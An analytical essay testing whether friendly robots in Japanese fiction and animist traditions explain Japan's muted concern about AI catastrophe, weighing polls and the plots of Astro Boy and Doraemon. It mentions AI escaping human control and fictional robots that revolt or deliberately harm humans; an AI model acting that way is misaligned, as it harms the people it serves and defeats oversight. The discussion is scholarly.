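# Do Friendly Robots in Popular Culture Explain Japan's Muted Concern About AI Catastrophe?

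## The claim and the steps it depends on

The friendly-robot explanation tries to explain why people in Japan seem to worry less about AI catastrophe than people in the United States or Britain. Its proponents point to popular fiction, in which generations of Japanese children met robots as friends and helpers. They also point to animism, the attribution of spirit or life to animals, places and objects, which has roots in Japan's Shinto and Buddhist traditions. They argue that people who grow up with both welcome talk of thinking machines and are untroubled by warnings about them. The concern in question, AI doom concern, is the worry that advanced AI could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Someone without it can still worry about jobs, privacy or faked videos.

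Theories of this kind were still circulating in the autumn of 2026. In *Japan Doesn't Love AI As Much As You Think It Does*, Allen (2026) reports coming across several, most of them based on Shinto, as well as Japanese commentators who attribute their compatriots' ease with ChatGPT to growing up with cartoon robots. Allen dislikes all such theories and points out that nobody explains American enthusiasm for chatbots by Puritan ideas of good and evil. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the explanation is false.

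### Two robots and some vocabulary

Astro Boy, also known in English as Mighty Atom, is a robot in the shape of a small boy and the hero of a comic that Osamu Tezuka began in the early 1950s. *Robots and pensioners to the rescue* (Sakurai, 2017) describes Astro Boy's world as an imagined early twenty-first century in which humans live alongside robots, most of them friendly. Doraemon, who first appeared in 1969, is an earless blue robot cat from the twenty-second century. Marshall, in a study of the cartoon, describes his job as caring for a ten-year-old boy called Nobita as his constant companion.

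Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves itself so fast that human life changes in ways no one can foresee. *Uncanny Valets*, by the historian of science Amanda Rees, uses the word more loosely, for the point where machines become smarter than humans. Some people look forward to the singularity and others dread it, so a warm reception for the idea doesn't by itself show what people think of the risks.

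Fear of AI catastrophe reached a wide public in 2023, when hundreds of AI leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (The Japan Times, 2025).

### How its proponents put it

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, gave a version of this explanation that later writers keep quoting. In his 2018 Wired essay *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, he wrote that the Japanese do not fear "our new robot overlords" and are "kind of looking forward to them". The city of Niiza, just north of Tokyo, had even registered Astro Boy as a resident. But Ito conceded that Western children had friendly robots too, such as R2-D2, and he attributed the difference to religion and slavery.

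The religious half of the argument came from a Japanese professor, whose name Ito could not remember, at a Honda Foundation meeting in the late 1980s. On this account, humans are nothing special in Shinto, and spirits live in rocks, tools, houses and even empty spaces. Judaism, Christianity and Greek thought set humans apart, and people shaped by those traditions find it childish or sinister to treat a thing as if it had a spirit. The professor showed a picture of a Japanese factory robot that wore a cap, had a name and worked as part of the team. Ito also quoted Tezuka as saying that the Japanese accept robots along with insects and rocks, with "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance".

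The argument about slavery is Ito's own, and he offered it more tentatively. Societies that enslaved people on an industrial scale feared that the enslaved would rise up, and Ito wondered whether that fear now contributes to the Western fear of robots. Japan had something like slavery, he wrote, but never on that scale.

These two arguments conflict more than the essay suggests. If the memory of slavery makes Westerners afraid, then the West is the exception, and neither Shinto nor comics is needed to explain Japanese calm. Ito's evidence is also thin. It consists of childhood memories, a professor's talk and a quotation from an interested party, and Ito admitted that "as a Shinto" he was biased. He also called Shinto the official national religion of Japan, but Japan has had no state religion since the Second World War.

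The thesis is thirty years older than Ito's essay. Frederik Schodt, an American translator and interpreter, toured factories in the United States around the end of 1984 and noticed how few industrial robots they used. He wrote *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988) after asking why Japan was doing so much better, and concluded that he had to "look beyond the machine" to culture. Katayama writes in *Meet the Man Who Predicted Japan's Humanoid Robot Craze* that people in 1980s Japan were already excitedly using the phrase "robot kingdom".

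The roboticist Hans Moravec, reviewing Frederik Schodt's *Inside the Robot Kingdom* for American Scientist, reduced the cultural argument to two factors that "may" have contributed: that Japan skipped the terrible early stages of the industrial revolution, and that its animistic religions spared it the Western image of the soulless mechanism. Schodt also gave fiction a role, writing in a passage quoted by MIT Technology Review that over the years the public came to link Mighty Atom, and robots generally, with "a wonderful future" that science could provide. Takanori Shibata, a robot researcher at a Japanese government laboratory, told the same magazine that thanks to Mighty Atom, Japanese people "think humanoid robots always help humans".

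Schodt was explaining the spread of robot arms on assembly lines. A worker could name a welding machine without taking a view on whether a superintelligence would spare humanity, a question hardly anyone was asking in 1988.

Danit Gal, then at Keio University in Tokyo, brought the argument closer to AI. In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, Gal (2019) placed Japan, China and South Korea on a spectrum from treating AI and robots as tools to treating them as partners. She examined official policy, academic thought and local practice, and popular culture, and placed Japan in the partner range. Heath (2020), summarizing the chapter, lists her grounds: Astro Boy and Doraemon, television dramas about robot lovers, the humanoid robot Pepper performing as a Buddhist priest, and religious rites for broken Aibo robot dogs, which Gal traced to animism.

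Gal noted that South Korean dramas often cast robots as family members, friends and love interests, yet she put the country in the tool range because its policies set humans firmly above machines. So friendly stories about robots can coexist with official policies that treat them less warmly. Gal offered her categories as a description of how people relate to AI, not as a measure of fear.

Bill Benzon, an American writer on culture, applied the idea to AI catastrophe. In *Who's losing sleep at the prospect of AIs going rogue?* (2022) he asked whether anyone knew what the Japanese thought about AI as an existential threat, and answered in the post's title: "As far as I can tell, not the Japanese." He cited Schodt on the Shinto ceremonies that welcomed new robots to the assembly line, and quoted Ito at length. He added, from his own reading of Astro Boy, that some of its robots run amok but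 none comes close to threatening all of humanity. Benzon acknowledged that attitudes to robots are not "quite the same thing" as attitudes to rogue AI, "but very close", and the argument depends heavily on how close they are.

He also printed a reply that undercuts his claim. The correspondent, who signs as Erusian, said that AI catastrophism hardly exists outside a few subcultures around northern California, but warned that the reply was speculation from half-remembered television. If Erusian is right, Japan's muted concern is normal, and the cultural explanation is needed for California instead.

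### Its use inside AI safety

AI risk researchers have used the explanation to account for their own reception in Japan. On 11 and 12 March 2023, Conjecture, an AI safety company from London, and Araya, a technology company from Tokyo, held a conference to introduce Japanese researchers to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* lists what went badly, including "ontology barriers", meaning that the two sides started from different assumptions about what kinds of things exist. The organisers thought that "Buddhist- and Shinto-inspired axioms" lead Japanese thinkers to conclude that a superintelligence would be conscious and "aligned by default", and they considered it superficial to say only that Japan is optimistic about technology.

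This is the most ambitious version of the explanation, because it goes directly from religion to superintelligence without relying on friendly robots in popular culture. The organisers attached one piece of testimony to it, which fits badly. A senior researcher from RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute, had told the conference that controlling a superintelligence is obviously impossible but that living alongside one seems possible. Someone who thinks a superintelligence will be aligned by default has no need to worry about control, whereas this researcher had considered control and given up on it. Most people who signed the extinction statement would find that premise alarming.

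Benzon commented on the organisers' report, recommending Schodt's book and his own post quoting Ito. The organisers thanked him, saying they had had "intuitions in this direction" and were glad to substantiate them. The same explanation appears in Ito, in Benzon and in an AI safety organisation's report, but these should not count as three independent observations.

Hiroshi Yamakawa chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit that works on brain-inspired AI. He is also a director of the AI Alignment Network in Japan and a former editor of the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. He listed reasons why Japan "tends to be passive" in discussions of existential risk from AI. One entry, on a culture that aims at coexistence with AI, covers both polytheism and "AI-friendly anime". He wrote that these encourage people to see AI as a cooperative being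 and so to underestimate the risks. The seven other entries include deference to superiors, the language barrier and weak awareness of how fast AI is advancing. He did not say how much each reason matters.

The ideal of coexistence, kyōsei in Japanese, can also serve as a plan for dealing with danger. In 2025 a Japanese researcher circulated a statement in which he argued that if people cannot stop AI from becoming smarter than they are, they should join it as an equal partner. According to a column published by NDTV, he contrasted America's Terminator with Astro Boy and Doraemon and thought Asian cultures were more likely to see machines as peers. He takes superhuman AI quite seriously, and his proposal for responding to it draws on Astro Boy.

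### Five steps

Laid end to end, the explanation makes five claims:

1. Friendly machines dominate Japanese robot fiction, to a greater degree than they dominate robot fiction elsewhere.
2. Animism blurs the line between people and things, so that a machine with a mind seems neither unnatural nor threatening.
3. The stories and the animism make people warm to robots.
4. This warmth extends from robots to superintelligence.
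5. AI doom concern in Japan is therefore low.

Either fiction or animism could support the explanation alone, at least in principle, so a reader who finds the argument from Shinto unconvincing can still accept the one from Astro Boy. The other three claims all have to hold. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all three hold is about 51 per cent. That figure doesn't include any doubts about the roles of fiction and animism.

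The explanation first requires that friendly machines dominate Japanese fiction. If they do, a count of popular Japanese works should find many more helpers than menaces, and a higher ratio of helpers to menaces than in American works. A large and popular body of Japanese stories about machines that rebel or rule would be strong evidence against this. Fortune (2013) acknowledged that Japan has produced its "fair share of ruthless Terminator-style sci-fi robots" and claimed only that many others are friendly helpers. Ito's first example of the happy fiction of his childhood is *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, a series in which humanity comes close to annihilation.

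Animism can help explain Japan's muted concern only if Japanese people attribute spirit or mind to manufactured things more readily than people elsewhere do, and see those spirits as mostly friendly. The second condition is needed because believing that a thing has a spirit doesn't imply believing that the spirit is kind. This part of the explanation would fail if surveys found no such national difference, or if people who believe in spirits in objects fear them as often as they befriend them.

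If either influence makes people warm to robots, the effect must appear within countries as well as between them. Japanese people who watched more robot cartoons, or who hold stronger animistic beliefs, should like robots more than other Japanese people do. *AI人工物に対する意識と個人の心理的態度の関係* (Koga, Persson and Laaksoharju, 2022) looked for roughly this kind of link among individuals in Japan and Sweden. It examined how negative attitudes to AI artefacts correlated with animistic belief, the influence of films and anime, fear of unemployment and other traits. The similarities between the two countries' correlations were more notable than anything peculiar to Japan. The two influences could therefore explain a national difference only if Japan has more of the relevant belief or more of the relevant cartoons. Causation could also run the other way, since a public that already likes robots will buy comics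 about nice ones.

The explanation depends most on the step from friendly robots to superintelligence, but this step has received the least argument. If it holds, people in Japan who are fond of robots should worry less about AI takeover than people who are not, even among those of the same age and education who know the warnings equally well. If fondness for robots turns out to be unrelated to fear of superintelligence, the explanation fails, even if characters like Doraemon are widely loved. In *AIと安心感*, a talk on AI and the sense of security, the science and technology scholar Osamu Sakura (2022) observed that AI is software without colour, shape or smell, and that people need a concrete icon to picture it. Affection for a robot with a face may therefore not extend to a program in a data centre, though it might extend easily if the icon that comes to a Japanese mind is Astro Boy. Sakura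 hypothesised that techno-animism, the extension of animist attitudes to manufactured things, could calm needless anxiety about AI, which suggests that some people are anxious about it.

The last step is the fact to be explained, that Japanese people are less worried about AI catastrophe than people elsewhere. Low concern should appear when pollsters ask them directly about extinction or loss of control, and it should remain after correction for response style, a habit of answering surveys (avoiding extremes, for example) that is independent of the question's content. If Japanese respondents are as worried as Americans, there is no muted concern to explain, and if they are calm but no calmer than Brazilians or Italians, their calm doesn't need an explanation specific to Japan, such as Astro Boy. Writers often support this step with figures about something else. Rees, introducing the contrast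 between a fearful West and a welcoming East, cited a 2018 survey in which 65 per cent of Chinese respondents expected robots and AI to improve job opportunities, which measures neither Japanese opinion nor concern about catastrophe.

### How much culture explains, and for whom

Proponents differ in how much they attribute to culture. In the strong version, culture is the main cause, and without friendly robots and animism, Japanese concern would rise to roughly the American level. Oxford Political Review's *Robot Dialectics* (2019) is close to this version. Its subtitle sets "Western Revolutionaries" against "Japanese Companions", and it quotes Ito on spirits in tools and rocks. The title of Ito's own essay also fits the strong version. Ueda and Kimura's *「人工知能」と「人間」が共存する社会* (2017; "A society where AI and humans coexist") similarly contrasts anime with Hollywood, which it ties to a Christian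 belief that only humans have minds.

The weak version of the claim is that culture is one of several contributing causes. Yamakawa's list is a clear example. Hagerty and Rubinov (2019) are even more cautious in *Global AI Ethics*. They wrote that Mighty Atom is "perhaps" a reason for less hesitancy about living with robots, but noted that most Japanese families are unwilling to use robots to look after elderly relatives. They also warned against treating a culture as a list of traits that everyone in a country shares.

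The strong and weak versions of the claim need different evidence. For the strong version to hold, differences in fiction and belief would have to explain most of the gap in concern between Japan and other countries. Places that share Japan's institutions and its distance from English-language debate, but not its friendly fictional robots, should also be markedly more worried. The weak version is much harder to refute, because almost any childhood influence has some effect on somebody. It is informative only if someone specifies how large the effect is.

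It also matters who is supposed to be unworried. Ito and Benzon wrote about "the Japanese" in general. Conjecture based its diagnosis on meeting researchers at a conference, and Yamakawa meant the people and institutions that might join debates on existential risk. Officials are another group, and Gal found that Japan's official principles were drifting toward the view of AI as a tool while its society sought out machines as partners.

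Hiroki Habuka, a former official at Japan's economy ministry, applies the friendly-robot explanation to policymakers. In *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, he said that robots in anime and manga had made machines "like friends of ourselves", and that this might go back to beliefs about spirits in animals, trees and stones: "So why not in computers?" He also cited an ageing population and a shortage of workers. But he was explaining why the government promotes AI, which it could do while worrying about catastrophe. His account of recent policy also fits poorly with a cultural cause, because the policy changed within about a year while the robot stories and religious beliefs stayed the same. In early 2024 the ruling party proposed regulating the most powerful AI models, and a government white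 paper in May of that year did the same. By February 2025 a government study group had backed away from the idea. Habuka attributed this to the difficulty of assessing the risks, changing attitudes in Washington and Brussels, and an election that left the ruling party without a majority.

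## How worried about AI people in Japan say they are

The friendly-robot explanation is meant to account for low concern about AI catastrophe in Japan, and polls partly support the claim that concern is low. Japanese adults are much less likely than Americans to say that AI products make them nervous, and somewhat less likely to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life. The evidence on extinction and loss of control is thinner and doesn't show a large gap.

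### Concern about AI in daily life

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the results of Pew Research Center surveys in 25 countries. Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel" and offered three answers. In Japan, 28 per cent said they were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent more excited than concerned, and 55 per cent equally concerned and excited. Among 5,023 Americans, the figures were 50, 10 and 38 per cent. Pew surveyed the Americans in June 2025, nearly all of them online. It carried out the other surveys between 8 January and 26 April, by telephone in Japan.

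The size of the difference depends on how we treat the middle answer, which is being equally concerned and excited. The share who are mainly concerned is 22 points higher in the United States than in Japan. If we count everyone who is at least as concerned as excited, the gap is only 5 points, with 83 per cent in Japan and 88 per cent in the United States. If we leave out people who gave the middle answer, 64 per cent of the remaining Japanese are mainly concerned, against 83 per cent of the remaining Americans. On all these counts, concern is more common than excitement in Japan.

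Japanese adults have not simply failed to notice AI. In the same survey, 53 per cent said they had heard or read a lot about it, the highest share in any of the 25 countries and six points above the American figure. But Pew described AI to them as something designed to learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, so a person could truthfully say they had heard a lot about it without having come across the argument that AI might take over.

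Among Japanese adults aged 50 and over, 38 per cent were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16 per cent of those aged 35 to 49 and 14 per cent of those under 35. Age made much less difference in the United States, where 54 per cent of the oldest group and 47 per cent of the youngest were mainly concerned. The gap between the two countries was therefore 16 points among the oldest adults and 33 points among the youngest.

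In Japan, people over 50 are the most likely to be concerned, which counts slightly against the friendly-robot explanation. Born in 1975 or earlier, they belong to the generations that first grew up with Astro Boy and Doraemon. This doesn't refute the explanation, because younger Japanese people know Doraemon too, and older adults are more concerned than younger ones in most of the countries Pew surveyed. But the gap between Japanese and American concern is about twice as large among people under 35 as among older people, and a childhood influence shared by all ages wouldn't by itself produce that difference.

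Pew's figures don't support the idea that people in Japan are relaxed because they expect their government to keep AI under control. Only 41 per cent of Japanese adults had at least some trust in Japan to regulate AI effectively, about the same as the 44 per cent of Americans who trusted the United States to do so. Poushter and colleagues found that trust within Japan was more common among people who were mainly excited about AI (52 per cent) than among those who were mainly concerned (32 per cent). But that pattern appears in most of the countries surveyed, and it can't explain why a public with so little trust in its regulators is less concerned than the American public.

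### Nervousness about AI products

The figures most favourable to the explanation come from the AI Monitor, a yearly survey by the polling company Ipsos. In the 2026 edition, 31 per cent of people in Japan said products and services using AI made them nervous, the second-lowest share in 32 countries, compared with 64 per cent in the United States (Ipsos, 2026). In Japan, 47 per cent said the same products and services made them excited, slightly below the international average.

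Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so people can report both or neither. In Japan, the share who say they are excited is 16 points higher than the share who say they are nervous, but in North America as a whole, 29 per cent say they are excited and 65 per cent say they are nervous.

In the autumn of 2023, Ipsos (2023) interviewed about 2,000 people in Japan aged 16 to 74 online, as part of a 30-country survey on its Global Advisor platform. Pew's results suggest that leaving out people over 74 would make the Japanese look a little less worried than they are, since concern rises steeply with age in Japan. Ipsos used the same cut-off in the United States, where age makes less difference, so the cut-off could widen the gap between the two countries by a few points, but it could hardly create a 33-point gap.

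The wording is a bigger limitation. "Products and services using AI" brings to mind a chatbot, a customer service line or perhaps a translation app. Respondents may be comfortable with these and still think a future superintelligence could kill everyone. They may also be nervous because a chatbot once gave them bad medical advice, without ever having thought about superintelligence.

Low nervousness in Japan also doesn't mean that people there have embraced AI. In an earlier international survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG, 55 per cent of Australians accepted AI, and Japan was one of only three countries with a lower share. Japanese respondents were the least interested in learning more about AI. People can be calm about a technology because they trust it or because they aren't paying much attention to it, and only trust resembles what people feel for Doraemon.

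Japanese attitudes to AI may be changing. Morning Consult (2026), an American polling and data company, called Japan "a case study in AI trust takeoff". ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each increased their share of Japanese users by 15.5 percentage points within a year, and trust rose along with use. If Japanese trust in AI began rising sharply only recently, the cartoons of the 1950s and 1960s are at best an indirect cause. The cartoons may have made people more willing to trust chatbots after trying them, but ordinary experience with a useful product would produce the same trend.

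### Do Japanese respondents simply agree less?

Response style could distort these comparisons if Japanese respondents decline to answer more often, agree with fewer statements, or prefer the middle of a scale.

The first is easy to check. In Japan, 31 per cent told Ipsos they were nervous and 55 per cent that they weren't, which leaves 14 per cent without a definite answer. In the United States the figures were 64 and 29 per cent, leaving 7. Keeping only the definite answers gives:

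- Japan: 31 / (31 + 55) = 36 per cent nervous
- United States: 64 / (64 + 29) = 69 per cent nervous

The gap is 33 points either way, and non-answers don't account for all of it. Even if every undecided person in Japan were nervous and every undecided American were calm, 45 per cent of people in Japan would be nervous, compared with 64 per cent of Americans.

It is harder to dismiss the possibility that Japanese respondents are reluctant to agree with survey statements in general. Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that publishes the AI Index, charted agreement with eight of Ipsos's statements about AI in more than 30 countries. Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement on all eight, both for statements favourable to AI and for those that were not. Ipsos's *AI in Asia* (2026) also identifies Japan as a country with lower levels of both excitement and nervousness.

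Japanese respondents were also less likely to agree with a statement that had no emotional content. Between 26 May and 9 June 2023, Ipsos (2023) asked people in 31 countries whether they had a good understanding of what AI is. Japan came last at 43 per cent, compared with 67 per cent both in the United States and on average. The 24-point gap may be partly real ignorance and partly modesty, but none of it reflects fear of AI or fondness for it.

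If response style explained the whole shortfall and lowered every Japanese answer by 24 points, Japanese nervousness would really be about 55 per cent, and the gap with the United States would shrink from 33 points to 9. This correction is surely too large. It would also raise Japanese excitement from 47 to 71 per cent, level with Malaysia, which is hard to reconcile with how little interest people in Japan show in learning about AI. The true correction is probably between nothing and 24 points, but nobody has established its size.

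If a habit of disagreeing lowers both answers equally, correcting for it doesn't change the gap between them. Excitement would still exceed nervousness by 16 points in Japan, whereas in North America nervousness exceeds excitement by 36 points. The polls are therefore good evidence that AI products please people in Japan more than they worry them, but weaker evidence that only a third of people there are nervous.

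Some of the 55 per cent of Japanese respondents who told Pew they were equally concerned and excited about AI may have been unsure rather than had mixed feelings. The question had no "not sure" option, and only 1 per cent volunteered that they didn't know. Pew did offer that option in its questions about regulation, and 27 per cent in Japan were not sure whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 37 per cent were not sure about the European Union. Both were the highest shares of any country in the survey.

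But Japanese respondents don't always choose moderate answers. When Pew asked about trust in China to regulate AI, 39 per cent in Japan chose "no trust at all", the most extreme answer available, and another 34 per cent chose "not too much". This suggests that people in Japan will express strong opinions in a telephone survey when they have them. Most Japanese adults probably don't have an equally strong opinion about AI in daily life.

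### Extinction and loss of control

Neither Pew nor Ipsos asked about catastrophe in these questions, but the British government did, shortly before it hosted an international AI safety summit in November 2023. The polling company Deltapoll conducted the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* for the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, interviewing people online in nine countries between 9 and 13 October. It interviewed 1,137 people in Japan and 1,126 in the United States, and weighted the results to represent each country's adults.

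One survey question repeated the extinction statement almost word for word. In the headline findings, public agreement ranged from 40 per cent in Germany to 56 per cent in South Korea. No more than 13 per cent disagreed in any country.

Those limits mean that at least 40 per cent of Japanese respondents agreed and at most 13 per cent disagreed, so among people who took a side, at least three agreed for every one who disagreed. The American figure lies within the same limits, so the Japanese figure can be at most 16 points above or below it, which is half the gap in nervousness that Ipsos found in 2026.

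Japan had the lowest agreement of the nine countries on two other questions. In Japan 59 per cent agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI for safety, against 76 per cent in Britain and Singapore, and 51 per cent supported a government-backed AI safety institute, against 65 per cent in Italy. Taken alone, these results suggest muted concern, but muted concern about AI catastrophe should show most clearly on the extinction statement, where Germany had the lowest agreement. A general reluctance to agree with survey statements would explain Japan's last places on testing and the institute. If so, Japanese agreement with the extinction statement was rather high for a country whose respondents tend not to agree with survey statements.

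People can easily agree that a risk should be a priority without worrying about it, as many would with asteroids. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also asked about worry directly. In nearly all of the nine countries, more than half of respondents were worried about humans losing control of AI, and similar majorities worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The headline findings don't identify the exceptions, so Japan may be one of them.

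A third result from the survey is consistent with the responses to the extinction statement. When asked to weigh the risks of AI against its benefits, the largest group in Japan thought the risks were greater. The same was true in the United States, while in Italy, Singapore and South Korea the largest group thought the benefits were greater. Japan's result would be surprising if people there saw AI as a friend.

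More recent evidence is less direct. Public First, a British research company, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of respondents placed AI among their top concerns for the next five years. The most common fears included unemployment, misuse and loss of human control over advanced systems, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Opinion on what AI would do to society was most negative on balance in the United States and Canada, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Japan was not among those five, so its respondents were less negative than Americans. That fits the Pew and Ipsos results, but it concerns AI's effect on society in general, and countries may rank differently on worry about takeover.

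Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reported from the same poll that the share of Americans who expected AI to make society better fell from 39 per cent in 2024 to 31 per cent in 2026, while the share who expected it to make society worse rose from 34 to 40 per cent. The only result Dahlkamp reported for Japan is that a majority there still saw the United States as the leading AI power, which does not show how worried they were about AI.

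The American balance fell from plus 5 points to minus 9 in two years, so any gap with Japan may have widened since Deltapoll's interviews in 2023, possibly because American opinion changed while Japanese opinion did not. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), a Pew report on 37 countries published in September 2026, described growing awareness of AI and growing concern in some places. Public First's results came out in mid-June, too early to show any effect of that summer's AI security incidents on Japanese opinion.

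### Why the surveys seem to disagree

Put side by side, the results look inconsistent.

| What people told the pollsters | Japan | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make them nervous (Ipsos, 2026) | 31% | 64% | 33 points |
| They are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Poushter and colleagues, 2025) | 28% | 50% | 22 points |
| They are at least as concerned as excited (same survey) | 83% | 88% | 5 points |
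| Reducing extinction risk should be a global priority (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023) | 40–56% | 40–56% | 16 points at most |

Some of the inconsistency comes from how the surveys were conducted. Ipsos and Deltapoll interviewed people online, while Pew used the telephone in Japan and mostly the internet in the United States. People tend to give more moderate answers to a live interviewer than online, which may have pushed a few more of Pew's Japanese respondents towards the middle. The surveys are also up to three years apart.

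The surveys' results differ mostly because their questions are about different things. Ipsos asks about nervousness over products people already use. Pew asks about concern over daily life, which takes in jobs, schools, fake videos and whatever else the respondent has in mind. Deltapoll asks about extinction, a subject most people will have had no reason to consider until a pollster raised it. A Japanese office worker might use a chatbot every day without worrying, have mixed feelings about its effect on her children's homework, and agree when asked that governments should guard against human extinction. Without contradicting herself, she would count as calm for Ipsos, neutral for Pew and concerned for Deltapoll.

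Western answers also differ between questions about nervousness and questions about extinction. YouGov asked people in several Western countries where nervousness about AI is common to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9 to 16 per cent included robots or AI, whereas 53 to 65 per cent included nuclear war. We can therefore infer little about fear of extinction from a high nervousness score, and there is no reason to think we can infer more from a low one. Japan also could not be far below these countries on the YouGov question, since the gap with the most worried of them would be only 16 points even if nobody in Japan chose AI.

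Attitudes vary even between uses of AI that sound alike. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) compares answers from 29 countries, including Japan, which national research teams collected between late 2022 and early 2026 for the International Social Survey Programme. People were asked how worried they were that machines, computer programmes and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years, and how comfortable they would be in a driverless car or having a robot operate on them. The Japanese were more comfortable than most with the car and the surgery. About 60 per cent of people across the 29 countries were worried about jobs, compared with 68 per cent in the United States, and the report singles out Finland and Lithuania, rather than Japan, as unusually calm on this question.

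Bautista and colleagues also calculated that only about 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in these attitudes lies between countries. The rest lies between people who live in the same country. Two Japanese people picked at random will therefore typically differ almost as much as a Japanese person and an American, which is a good reason to be careful when generalising about what "the Japanese" feel about AI.

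Two countries can still differ by 20 points when the national share is only 6 per cent. In this kind of model, the national share is usually σ² / (σ² + π²/3), where σ² is the variance between countries on the log-odds scale and π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance between individuals. If the share is 6 per cent, σ is about 0.46. With an average of 60 per cent worried, a country one standard deviation below the average would have about 49 per cent worried, and a country one standard deviation above would have about 70 per cent. National culture might explain such a gap, but so might age structure, news coverage, the job market and other differences between countries.

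### Opinion and public debate

Much of the talk about Japanese calm concerns public debate, which none of these polls was designed to measure. Polls record the opinions people give when asked, while public debate depends on people raising the subject themselves. Journalists write about it, members of parliament ask questions, researchers form groups, and campaigners protest, as they did outside OpenAI's London offices in February 2026. Japan could have a worried public but little debate, or a lot of debate but a public that isn't worried.

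There are signs of such a mismatch. AI Impacts' *Surveys of public opinion on AI* (2022, later updated) lists a 2023 poll by the Japanese news agency Kyodo in which nearly 70 per cent called for regulation of the development of AI bots. Those respondents may have been thinking of copyright or cheating in exams rather than catastrophe. Still, the poll makes it harder to read the government's later retreat from regulation as a sign that voters were relaxed about AI.

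Extensive debate can also coexist with little public worry. AI extinction is discussed much more in English than in Japanese, yet YouGov's figures suggest that in the West, too, few people regard AI as one of the most likely ways for humanity to end. A small number of researchers, writers and campaigners can produce a lot of debate. Japan might have less of it because it lacks a few hundred such people, and the general public's feelings might have little to do with it. Benzon's correspondent Erusian suspected much the same.

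A national poll can therefore be evidence for or against what Ito and Benzon wrote, but it can't test what Conjecture and Yamakawa wrote about researchers and institutions, however worried the public is. Testing those claims would take a survey of Japanese AI researchers, or a count of articles, parliamentary questions and signatures in Japan compared with the same counts in other countries.

Even for the general public, polls with fixed answers are a poor guide to whether anyone is "losing sleep", in the phrase from Benzon's title, because people choose from a list that already names the risk. It would be more revealing to ask Japanese and American adults an open question about what worries them in AI, and to count how many mention takeover or extinction without a prompt. Pollsters should also ask whether they had ever heard the warnings. More than half of Japanese adults have heard a lot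 about AI, but that doesn't mean they have heard the case for AI doom. People who haven't heard it can't have dismissed it, and we don't need Astro Boy or Shinto to explain why they aren't worried.

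## What Astro Boy and Doraemon say about machines

The friendly-robot explanation rests mainly on Astro Boy and Doraemon, who are both as kind as their reputation suggests. Their stories are less reassuring. Robots in *Astro Boy* live in servitude, suffer discrimination and sometimes revolt, and in two Doraemon films robots set out to enslave whole populations.

### A robot boy and the law he lives under

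Astro first appeared in April 1951 as a minor character in another of Tezuka's comics. Readers liked him, and the chief editor proposed giving him his own series. By Tezuka's account, he replied, "Hmm. But he is a robot." The editor wanted a robot who "cries, laughs and gets angry for justice", and the new series ran in the boys' magazine *Shōnen* from April 1952 to March 1968. So in 1952 Tezuka expected some resistance from schoolboys, which is hard to reconcile with his remark, later quoted by Ito, that the Japanese accept robots without resistance.

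In *Astro Boy*, Dr Tenma, head of the Ministry of Science, loses his son in a traffic accident and builds a robot, Astro, in the boy's likeness. Astro can't grow up, so Tenma turns against him and sells him to a circus. Professor Ochanomizu, the next head of the ministry, takes him in, builds him a robot family and sends him to school. Astro has 100,000 horsepower and uses it to protect people, many of whom despise robots. *About Tezuka Osamu*, on Tezuka's official website, notes that whenever there is trouble, the humans Astro fights for say they should have known not to trust a robot.

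In *Astro Boy*, the law forbids robots to hit humans, even when provoked. In one story, a schoolboy called Shibugaki hits a robot classmate and dares him to hit back, knowing the law forbids it. The robot hits him anyway. The Slings and Arrows' review of the volume containing this story, *Astro Boy Volume 19*, describes the laws as protecting humans while condemning robots to slavery.

In Tezuka's stories, the law forbids robots to harm humans, but some robots break it. According to the plot summaries in Astro Boy Online's *Volume 19*, a robot called Atlas was the first on record to hurt humans deliberately, and he contained a device called the Omega Factor. These plots don't support Benzon's claim, in *Who's losing sleep at the prospect of AIs going rogue?*, that robots in Tezuka's imaginary world couldn't harm humans because "that's their nature". Tezuka's readers did meet the idea that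 a robot's good behaviour depends on what somebody has put inside it.

### Tyrants' tools and rebels

In these stories, a dangerous person is often using the dangerous robot. In one from 1952 and 1953, a factory robot called Frankenstein malfunctions, wrecks the other robots and escapes, and a criminal then uses him as a weapon. Astro defeats him and turns him into a good robot. Yamamoto (2024), in *Representations of Nuclear Energy*, finds that stories like this take a naive view of science, in which it does good or evil depending on how people use it.

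"The Greatest Robot on Earth" (1964–65), which Baba (2007) calls the comic's most popular episode, has the same structure on a larger scale. A deposed sultan commissions a robot named Pluto to destroy the seven most powerful robots in the world, including Astro. Pluto is a menace because he obeys the sultan, so a child who knew only this story would have good reason to fear the people who command robots. Fear of superintelligence, by contrast, is mostly fear of a machine that disobeys.

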